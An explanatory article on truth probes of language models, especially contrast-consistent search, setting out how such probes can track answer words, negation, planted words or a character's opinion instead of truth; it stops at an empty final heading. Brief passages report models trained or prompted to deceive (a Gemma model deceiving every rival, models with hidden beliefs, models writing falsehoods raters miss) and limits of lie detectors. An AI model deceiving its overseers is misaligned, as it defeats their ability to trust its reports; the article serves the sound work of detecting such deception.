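# Separating truth from answer format in contrast-pair probes of language models

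## What a contrast-pair probe reads, and how format can pass for truth

A large language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It computes many intermediate numbers for each prediction, and researchers can record them while the model processes a sentence. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the sentence from those numbers. A common way to probe for truth uses contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the answer attached to the same question or statement, such as "Yes" and "No". One text in each pair is right and the other is wrong, so a probe that tells them apart may be detecting truth, but it may also be detecting the word "Yes".

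Such probes interest researchers because what a model writes can differ from what it can work out. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. A model trained to please human raters may write falsehoods that the raters cannot catch. A probe would bypass the output, and there is some reason to expect it to find a representation of truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true ones, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

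### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The model then has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a new vector for each token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it. These new vectors are the activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries each.

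Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information moves only forwards through the text. The activation over "Paris" cannot depend on the word "France", which comes later, but the activation over the closing full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Most truth probes therefore read the activation over the last token, at one chosen layer.

A linear probe reduces that activation to a single number. Write h for the activation, μ for the average activation over the training texts, and w for a vector of weights with as many entries as h. The score is

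s = w · (h − μ),

that is, the entries of h − μ, each multiplied by its weight and then added up. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space and the score measures how far the text lies along it. To find w, Poulis and colleagues pass s through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives a number between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until these numbers match the true/false labels of the training statements as well as they can. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also try a simpler recipe, in which w is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. Under either recipe, anything that shifts the activation by a vector v shifts the score by w · v. It makes no difference to the arithmetic whether v has anything to do with truth.

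The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one, with ties counting half. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance. A value of 0 is a perfect reversal, which takes as much information as a value of 1 but has the wrong sign. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a probe fitted on affirmative statements as generalising to negated ones if its AUROC is above 0.5. That is a low bar, since many properties besides truth can produce a ranking somewhat better than chance.

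### The eight cells

Marks and Tegmark built one data set from the pattern "The city of [city] is in [country]" and another by inserting "not" into the same statements. To turn such a statement into a contrast pair, a researcher places it in a template, the fixed wording around the statement and the answer word. One half might read "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: Yes", while the other ends in "No". Burns and colleagues note two salient differences between the halves: the final word differs, and one half is true while the other is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, searches without labels for a direction that classifies the halves oppositely. The answer word and the truth value both change between the halves of every pair, so a direction that separates the halves may track the answer word rather than truth.

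Three codes are enough to describe any text in this family. The first, c, is +1 if the core proposition (the statement with any negation removed) is true and −1 if it is false. Polarity, p, is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The answer word, a, is +1 for "Yes" or "True" and −1 for "No" or "False". Content and negation get separate codes because, according to *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), changing a single operator can flip the polarity of an event while largely preserving its content.

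A negation reverses the truth value, so the truth of the statement as written is t = c × p. "Yes" affirms that statement and "No" denies it, so the completed text is correct exactly when t and a have the same sign, which makes its correctness t × a. Covering every combination also requires a false core proposition, such as "The city of Paris is in Australia."

| Statement and answer word | c | p | a | t = c × p | t × a |
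|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in France. No | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. Yes | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. No | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. Yes | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is in Australia. No | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. Yes | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
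| Paris is not in Australia. No | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The negated rows depend on the assumption that "No" after a negated statement denies the statement, which in ordinary usage it often doesn't. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that when language models answer questions such as "Do you not agree with what X did?", both "yes" and "no" appear before both judgements. A template that presents a complete statement and asks whether it is correct should reduce the ambiguity. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put the statement in quotation marks and use "correct" and "incorrect" as the answer words, which should help further.

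Now suppose a researcher uses only affirmative statements. In the four affirmative rows p is always +1, so t = c, and the columns for statement truth and core proposition are identical. A probe fitted to predict t and a probe fitted to predict c receive the same activations and labels, so they are the same probe. If the test statements are also affirmative, accuracy cannot show which of the two the probe reads, however large the data set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing, meaning that two labels agree on every fitting example, so the fit does not determine what the score means.

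Negated statements distinguish the two readings, because for them t = −c. A probe that reads the core proposition ranks false negated statements above true ones, and its AUROC for t is exactly one minus its AUROC for c. Levinstein and Herrmann found a partial reversal. Their probes, fitted on data with few negations, classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones, where guessing would give about 50. Poulis and colleagues found a nearly complete reversal in layers 4 to 10. A probe fitted on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on other affirmative city statements from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 in those layers. In the middle layers, probes fitted in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements can therefore read either t or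 c in the same model, depending on the layer.

### Four rivals to truth

The answer word is the most obvious thing a probe might detect instead of truth, since in a contrast pair the probe often reads the activation at that very token. Marks and Tegmark normally read the activation at the full stop, but when they read it at the statement's final word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes sorted statements by that word, with clusters for sentences ending in "China" whether true or false. Over the eight cells, a score equal to a has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness. If every statement in the set is true, however, t × a equals a and the same score reaches 1. The AUROC rises gradually with the share of true statements, so a detector of the word "Yes" already reaches 0.8 when eight in ten are true.

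Negation can similarly stand in for truth. If a researcher starts from a list of facts and makes the false statements by inserting "not", then c is +1 throughout and t equals p. A detector of the word "not", with its sign reversed, would then label every statement in the data set correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" among the properties that a probe might pick up from a limited data set, along with being easy to verify online and being commonly believed.

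The core proposition is harder to catch. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the statement contains "not", and Marks and Tegmark name "close association" as a feature that could pass for truth on affirmative statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.85 across their city statements and at −0.63 across the negated versions. c records a fact about geography, not the familiarity of a pair of words, but the two almost always coincide in statements about large cities, and separating them would require true statements with unfamiliar pairings. Text probability does not fully explain what truth probes detect, though. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. On data where probability and truth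 are negatively correlated, these probes did worse than chance, unlike their better truth probes.

The table has no column for the template because all eight cells use the same one, so its influence can't be measured from this set. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed after "Is the following correct?" and found that, for simple factual tasks, the two fitted directions were almost at right angles. The two versions also end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, but a control run with a full stop in both gave consistent results in the layers where truth becomes readable. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions agreed well with one another, so in these experiments the presence of a request for judgement mattered more than its wording. Schouten and colleagues also found that putting unrelated sentences or strings of random characters before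 a statement often changed the probe's output.

Any of these rivals can affect a probe's score without replacing truth entirely. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with a two-line example that a score can mix truth with a smaller amount of a nuisance, meaning any other property of the text that affects the score, and still rank every true item above every false one.

### The parallel with questionnaires

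Questionnaire researchers have long dealt with the same kind of confusion. If a sociability scale contains only items such as "I enjoy parties" and "I like meeting strangers", where agreement counts towards the trait, a respondent who agrees with every item regardless of content (acquiescence) gets the same score as a very sociable one. The standard remedy is to key some items the other way, for example "I would rather spend the evening alone", so that agreement counts against the trait. In the codes above, keying corresponds to t and the response to a. Each item adds keying times response to the total, just as the correctness of a completed text is t × a. When all items are keyed the same way, this product depends only on the response.

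The parallel is loose because a researcher fixes a questionnaire's scoring key before anyone answers, whereas a probe's key, w, is fitted to texts, and usually labels, that the researcher chose. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing his advice. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not his opinions. A probe's scores can therefore appear to favor "Yes" because the model's activations differ strongly between "Yes" and "No", or because the training set paired "Yes" with correct texts too often.

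### True, represented as true, and stated

The t in the table is the statement's actual truth value, taken from an atlas. It can differ from whether the model represents the statement as true, and both can differ from the answer the model gives. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes all three in its scoring, where accuracy compares a model's belief with the ground truth and honesty compares its statement with its belief. The same distinctions apply to people. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a referee who makes an honest but untruthful call because paranoia has convinced him of a bribe that never happened.

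Labels usually record only whether a statement is true in the world. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, observe that Bissau may never have appeared in a model's training data. In that case the model has no basis for treating the statement as either true or false, and the label reflects the researcher's knowledge. Marks and Tegmark reduce this problem by using simple, uncontroversial statements about facts their models have very probably learned. They acknowledge that such statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

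The gap is widest where models make mistakes, play a role or answer falsely on purpose. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers and concluded that the probes may capture a model's internal belief rather than factual correctness, partly because the scores predicted when a model would retract an answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The retraction result supports the first reading but doesn't rule out the second, since a model might also retract an answer just because it fits poorly with the surrounding text.

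A model's stated answers can also differ from probe readings. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of their prompts. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while their probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Most of the other models were robust to the misleading prefix. The "Yes" or "No" in a contrast pair is not a stated answer in this sense, because the researcher wrote it and the model might have given the other one.

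Jayabahu's experiment shows how easily a fitted probe can fail to separate the truth from the prescribed answer. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward until it deceived every rival, a probe fitted on ally trials alone had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the near-zero score doesn't show that the model had lost the true bit. However, the prompt states the bit outright, and the successful probes may be reading a retained copy of it.

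Testing a claim about what a model represents as true requires models whose beliefs are known independently of the probe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, activation-based lie detectors had worked better on more capable models, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

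## Training a contrast-consistent probe and finding out what it learned

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, fits a probe to contrast pairs without true/false labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output). Without labels, the pairs, the preprocessing and the loss function determine what the probe learns. Several groups have since worked out fairly precisely what these three lead it to learn.

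### From pairs to answers

The researcher turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair and records the activation at the last token of each half, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

CCS next centres the two groups of activations separately, subtracting the mean of the "Yes" activations from every h⁺ and the mean of the "No" activations from every h⁻. Without this step, the two groups would form separate clusters, and the easiest distinction for the probe to find would be the one between "Yes" and "No".

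A linear probe and the logistic function then turn each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1. Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the results (the usual letter, p, already stands for polarity). CCS treats q⁺ as the probability that the "Yes" text is true and q⁻ as the probability that the "No" text is true. It then adjusts the weights to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

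consistency loss = [q⁺ − (1 − q⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(q⁺, q⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving 0 to everything. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest total loss.

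If a probe gives q⁺ = 0.8 and q⁻ = 0.3 for the question "Is Paris in France?", the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. If it gave 0.5 to both texts, the total would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe that gives every text the same value has its lowest loss at 0.4, where the total is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

To answer the question, CCS averages the two readings:

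½[q⁺ + (1 − q⁻)] = ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75.

With q⁺ = 0.8 and q⁻ = 0.3, the average of q⁺ and 1 − q⁻ is 0.75, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". Swapping the two values leaves the loss at 0.10 but lowers the average to 0.25, which means "No". The loss is the same for a probe that gets everything right and one that gets everything wrong, so the sign has to be chosen separately. Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both signs and kept the better accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. *OpenHalDet* also uses labels only to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to do this without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one of them must be false. The compound "A and B" is then false too, so the side where the probe puts it is the false side.

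A probe's sign may be right in one context and wrong in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports on CCS probes trained on Gemma 3, keeping only those with at least 90 per cent accuracy on held-out factual questions. These probes generalised decently when no conversation came before the question, but after a longer conversation they often did worse than chance, even on generic facts.

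### The 2022 results and where they came from

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and reading comprehension. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent over five of the models. (They left out T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.) Calibrated zero-shot prompting, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability after shifting the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time, scored 67.2 per cent. A supervised probe with access to the labels scored 83.7 per cent. The models are old and the figures are now mostly of historical interest, but CCS's four-point lead over prompting was the main evidence that an unsupervised search could find something like truth.

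They also considered whether a probe might only be detecting which answer word is more often right in a dataset. They showed, as evidence against this, that probes transferred between tasks with different answer words. A probe fitted on Amazon reviews, where the words were "Positive" and "Negative", averaged 71.8 per cent accuracy across datasets. Transfer is weaker evidence against the possibility that a probe combines the answer word with some other property of the text, which turned out to be the more serious concern.

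"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also used DeBERTa to test whether CCS merely recovers what the model's outputs already contain. The test put the answer word before the review but still read the activation at the end of the text, where the outputs should reveal little about the answer. CCS reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, against 71.6 per cent for a method that used the outputs.

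CCS's accuracy seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs rather than the loss function. Burns and colleagues also tried subtracting the centred h⁻ from the centred h⁺ for every question and finding the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. The answer to a question then depends only on which side of zero its difference falls along that direction. This method scored 70.1 per cent, and a related search for a direction with two distinct clusters scored 70.2. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note Emmons's observation that such variants reach 97 to 98 per cent of CCS's accuracy, though the current version of the table gives 98 to 99. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of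 the same accuracy would.

There is an algebraic reason for the similarity, which Schouten and Bloem (2025) set out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for a probe's scores on the two centred halves. Both have mean zero, so

variance of (s⁺ − s⁻) = mean of (s⁺)² + mean of (s⁻)² − 2 × mean of (s⁺ × s⁻).

The first two terms are large when scores are extreme, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when the two halves of a pair have scores of opposite sign, which is roughly what consistency requires. Maximising the variance of the differences therefore encourages both confidence and consistency without a special loss.

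*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) added a baseline missing from the original experiments. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because the better sign is chosen afterwards, so accuracy can't fall below 50 per cent. A reply from the CCS side noted that going from 75 to 95 per cent still cuts the errors to a fifth, and that good random directions suggest truth is prominent in the activations. Both points seem fair, but a CCS accuracy of 75 per cent on an easy dataset is still weaker evidence than it looks.

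Roger then trained twenty CCS probes in succession, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty probes. Removing a different direction, from the mean of the false texts to the mean of the true ones, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 per cent. So that single direction held all the linearly readable information about the labels, and each CCS probe had captured only part of it. The reply reasonably suggested that it may not matter which of the twenty directions CCS finds if they all sort the texts in the same way.

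### Any yes-no feature fits the loss

Burns and colleagues had motivated CCS by arguing that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the loss gives no such protection. Let g be any yes-no feature of the questions, with the value 1 or 0: whether the question mentions a river, for example, or whether it has an even number of words. Define a probe by q⁺ = g and q⁻ = 1 − g. Then

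consistency loss = [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = (g − g)² = 0

confidence loss = [min(g, 1 − g)]² = 0

because one of g and 1 − g is always 0. The averaged reading is ½[g + 1 − (1 − g)] = g. The probe therefore answers "Yes" exactly when the feature is present, and its loss is the lowest possible. The right answer to the question is one such g, and the loss ranks it no higher than the parity of the word count.

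A second theorem extends this to probes that aren't perfectly confident. It requires a small correction to the confidence loss, whose original form, from Burns and colleagues, rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. The corrected loss is the square of the smallest of q⁺, q⁻, 1 − q⁺ and 1 − q⁻. For the Paris question the smallest value is 0.2, so the total loss becomes 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Replacing both probabilities by one minus themselves gives q⁺ = 0.2 and q⁻ = 0.7. The total loss is still 0.05, but the averaged reading drops from 0.75 to 0.25. The same replacement can be made for any selection of questions, so every probe has a counterpart with the same loss and any chosen set of answers.

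As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express a given g, or that training would find it. Expressing g on the training questions alone is not much of an obstacle. With 600 pairs from one template and activations of 4,096 entries, a linear probe has more weights than there are texts, so it can usually produce any pattern of answers in which both "Yes" and "No" occur. Such a probe has memorised its questions and will be useless on new ones. This happens to some extent in practice. Roger found that CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20 on held-out questions, which is worse than the constant guess. A feature can compete with truth on new texts only if the activations carry it along a consistent direction, which has to be tested empirically.

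### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to the text. Their first experiment used film reviews and a template that ended by stating the sentiment as "positive" or "negative". After that statement, they added "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair got the same word. They then scored each probe separately against the review's sentiment and the added word.

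With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50 per cent for CCS, principal components and k-means clustering. Principal components and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" very well. Across 50 random starting points, many CCS probes identified the extra word with 100 per cent accuracy, while others did not. A supervised probe still worked, so sentiment could be read from the activations even though the unsupervised methods did not find it.

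The effect varied by dataset and model. On a topic-classification dataset, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, and principal component analysis and k-means mostly found it. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was also less affected, although some CCS probes trained on it still detected the extra word.

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with something closer to ordinary text, a character's opinion. Each prompt contained, in order, a description of Alice as an expert on film reviews, the review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" (chosen at random), the question "What do you think?", and the answer word. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This took only one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and T5, but about five with T5-FLAN-XXL.

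In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text are the same word, rather than what Alice believes. This explanation is simpler and fits the results equally well.

A third experiment rules out that explanation, because Alice never states a view on the item being tested. In worked examples at the start of the prompt, she answers topic questions correctly except when the topic is a company, and the text explains that she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but did well on the other topics. Because the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer, this experiment supports the general claim less strongly than the first two.

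The wording of the instructions also mattered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt first asked the model to read the question literally. A researcher without labels has no way to tell which template is right.

### Why centring leaves the distractor in

Centring removes the difference between the average "Yes" text and the average "No" text, but this isn't enough. To see why, let d be +1 when the planted word is "Banana" and −1 when it is "Shed". As before, a is the answer word and t is the truth of the statement, so t × a indicates whether the completed text is correct. (For a review, the statement is "the sentiment is positive".) Suppose that the activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by one of the terms in the table, and that d and t are balanced.

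| Term | In the "Yes" half | In the "No" half | What centring subtracts | Difference between the halves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | −1 | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| d | d | d | 0 | 0 |
| d × a | d | −d | 0 | 2d |
| t × a | t | −t | 0 | 2t |

Centring removes the term for the answer word alone, as intended. The term for the planted word alone is the same in both halves, so it cancels in their difference, and a probe that read only this term would incur the full consistency loss. The product of the two remains, because its average over all the "Yes" texts is the average of d, which is zero, so centring subtracts nothing. The difference between the halves is then 2d, which perfectly distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed".

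Correctness, the t × a term, has exactly the same form. It also averages to zero in each group, changes sign between the halves, and satisfies both losses. A method that takes the first principal component will return whichever of the two terms has the longer direction in activation space. More centring of the same kind can't help, because removing every product of a question feature with the answer word would also remove correctness. Removing format more selectively requires further information about which product is format and which is correctness.

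Labels supply that information. In a balanced set, d × a is uncorrelated with t × a, so putting weight on d × a does not improve a supervised fit. This is presumably why the supervised probes in these experiments were unaffected.

### Do models really represent such products?

The explanation assumes that the activations contain a separate direction for d × a. Sam Marks, who had worked on *The Geometry of Truth*, found that hard to believe when the distractor results appeared. The product of two ±1 codes is, up to sign, their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If a model used one dimension for the planted word and one for the answer word, the four combinations would lie at the corners of a square, with equal products at opposite corners. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear probe could read the product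 only if the activations represented it along a further dimension.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the distractor experiments, replied that this seemed to happen and that he had seen such structure in plots left out of the paper. He also suggested that the structure could be useful because, with directions for two features and for their product, later layers can compute any yes-no function of the two features as a weighted sum. When a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", it is useful for a model to compute at least one such product, because the truth of the statement and answer together depends on it.

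Marks thought the idea, applied generally, led to the absurd prediction that probes should fail whenever any feature that was constant in training changes. In practice, probes often generalise reasonably well. To see where the prediction comes from, suppose a model represents a feature A along one direction and the product A × B along another, at right angles to the first and equally long. If a probe for A is trained only on texts where B is +1, A and A × B are identical, so the probe puts equal weight on both directions. On texts where B is −1, the two contributions cancel, which leaves the probe at chance.

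To test this, Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the others. He probed layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. Linear probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy for every product he tried, including the product of speaker and negation, for which the model has no obvious use. When he centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, a probe for negation necessarily failed, but probes for products involving negation still succeeded, as the account of CCS requires. Marks conceded on the basis of these results that Shah had been right.

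Marks's own data suggest why probes generalise at all. Negation lay along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, but their product became visible only from the sixth onwards. If the direction for A is longer than the direction for A × B, the two contributions no longer cancel, and the probe gets the new texts right. A truth probe that Marks fitted on Alice's statements transferred to Bob's. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much poorer. We would expect the product to be strong in that case, because the truth of a statement is itself the product of its core proposition and its polarity.

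*Compressed Computation* (2025) finds a similar asymmetry in a small artificial network. A linear probe can read the XOR of two inputs, but it needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall as it needs to read one input. Most fitting procedures penalise large weights, so they will tend to learn the single input rather than the XOR.

Other researchers objected to parts of the argument. One suggested that the model need not compute products at all. If its representation of A shifts slightly but systematically when B is present, a probe can read the product from that shift. Another researcher probed a different model for the product of speaker and review sentiment and got at most 75 per cent accuracy, although each feature alone gave over 90. He described the result as preliminary. A further objection concerned the data Marks used to test whether products appear by accident in any large network.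 When he repeated his probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, some accuracies came out well below 50 per cent. Splitting a small, carefully balanced dataset into training and test parts can cause this, because a word that goes with true statements in one part must go with false ones in the other. Marks reran the comparison with 10,000 texts.

Shah and Marks never fully agreed on how surprising these failures were. Shah saw them as ordinary spurious correlation, with the product as the spurious feature. Marks replied that a researcher can balance a dataset against a handful of known features but not against every combination of them. Their disagreement matters little for CCS. Products are comparatively weak, which protects a supervised probe trained to find a simple feature but not CCS, because centring has removed the simple feature (the answer word) and the truth signal is itself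 a product that competes with other products. Shah advised keeping the contrast pairs and using them with labels.

The same reasoning is also a reason for some doubt about the early successes. Marks pointed out that a film review containing "great" is usually labeled correctly if "positive" follows it and incorrectly if "negative" does. The product of a detector for "great" and a detector for the answer word would therefore classify reviews quite well without any representation of truth. It could also work when the answer word comes at the start of the text, as in the DeBERTa test.

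### The 2025 re-analysis

Schouten and Bloem removed each of the two terms in the CCS loss function in turn. They used Llama-2-7B, with 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained on the confidence loss alone scored between 81 and 100 per cent, while probes trained on the consistency loss alone scored between 60 and 70 per cent. The consistency loss, which was meant to express the logic of truth, contributed much less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had added to rule out a trivial solution.

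They also tested whether the confidence loss does anything besides rule out that solution. To stop probes from outputting 0.5 everywhere, they fixed the length of the weight vector and removed the directions in which the training data do not vary. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone stayed low. They found that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). This pull explains why CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent.

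A proposed replacement for CCS measures consistency relative to variation. For a given direction, it adds the scores of the two halves of each pair and compares the variance of these sums with the variance of the "Yes" scores plus the variance of the "No" scores. One version uses the ratio of the two, which is 0 if the halves always have opposite scores, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are equal. Finding the directions with the lowest ratio is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. The new method matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and elsewhere its accuracy mostly falls between that of CCS's best and worst runs.

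In 2022, the first principal component of the differences did about as well as CCS, but that result does not hold at every token. The two scored about the same at the answer word. At the full stop after it, the first component scored 51 per cent on the city statements, 53 on Amazon reviews and 56 on number comparisons, while CCS scored over 90 on all three. The second component reached 97 per cent on the city statements, so using only the first component can miss an accurate one.

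The relative measure can't single out truth, since d × a and t × a both give a ratio of 0, but it is useful because it ranks directions by how well the pairs isolate them and gives each a score. For Amazon reviews, one direction scored far above the others. Two stood out for COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and on which CCS had averaged only 59 per cent accuracy. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. One option in a question is often more pleasant than the other, so changing the answer from "1" to "2" often changes the sentiment of the chosen option too. The second direction predicted the correct choice with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run, at 68.

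COPA matters because nobody added its distractor, sentiment, on purpose. Sentiment in COPA is the product of which option is more negative and which option the answer selects, the same kind of product as "Banana" times the answer word. Schouten and Bloem extend the calculation to sets of four texts that vary both truth and negation, but for ordinary pairs a person still has to inspect the list of directions and decide which one represents truth.

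### Prominent features in more realistic data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined how often probes learn such features instead of truth when the data look more like those of a real application. It compared CCS, principal components, prompting methods and probes trained on an easier labelled task. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

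In one experiment, the model judged two proposed solutions to a school mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers marked one solution at random. Adding a statement that a character agreed with the marked solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This hypothesis fits the ordering of the results, but they have no independent measure of salience.

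Another experiment used political statements with two sets of labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method separated the statements by leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method still did so when the prompt asked about correctness. The exception was a weighted combination of many principal components, but it did not help on a second dataset, where the methods tended to pick up toxicity instead of sexual explicitness. The failure is therefore not limited to CCS, and clearly asking the model for the truth does not prevent it. A more elaborate form of centring, which first sorts the activations into clusters, did not change the researchers' conclusions in the cases they tried.

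The same study tested what happens when most training examples have the same label. If a share s of the statements is true, the mean of t is m = 2s − 1, and centring changes t × a to (t − m) × a. The variance of t − m is 1 − m², which is 1 for a balanced set, about 0.04 when 99 per cent of the statements are true, and 0 when all of them are. Centring should then remove correctness along with the answer word.

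Canavan and colleagues' results matched half of this prediction. CCS and principal components did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well as on the balanced set or better, which the researchers call surprising. The algebra assumes that truth has only two values, but the model may represent some wrong solutions as more wrong than others. Some variation related to truth would then survive the centring, though nobody has tested this.

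The unsupervised methods did poorly on a more practical task, separating malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, none had an AUROC above 0.75. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance was already low on balanced data and attributes this partly to features such as the length of the answer. The probe trained on the easier labelled task reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with the smaller model.

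The last experiment mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some unsupervised methods learned mainly to tell mathematics from politics, and others were as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. In all these experiments, the researchers could see what had gone wrong because they had labels for the competing feature as well as for truth. Someone who uses an unsupervised probe because no labels exist would see only confident, consistent answers. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent, and recommend testing new methods on datasets with known distractors before relying on them where nobody can check the answers.

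## Agreement bias in people and in language models

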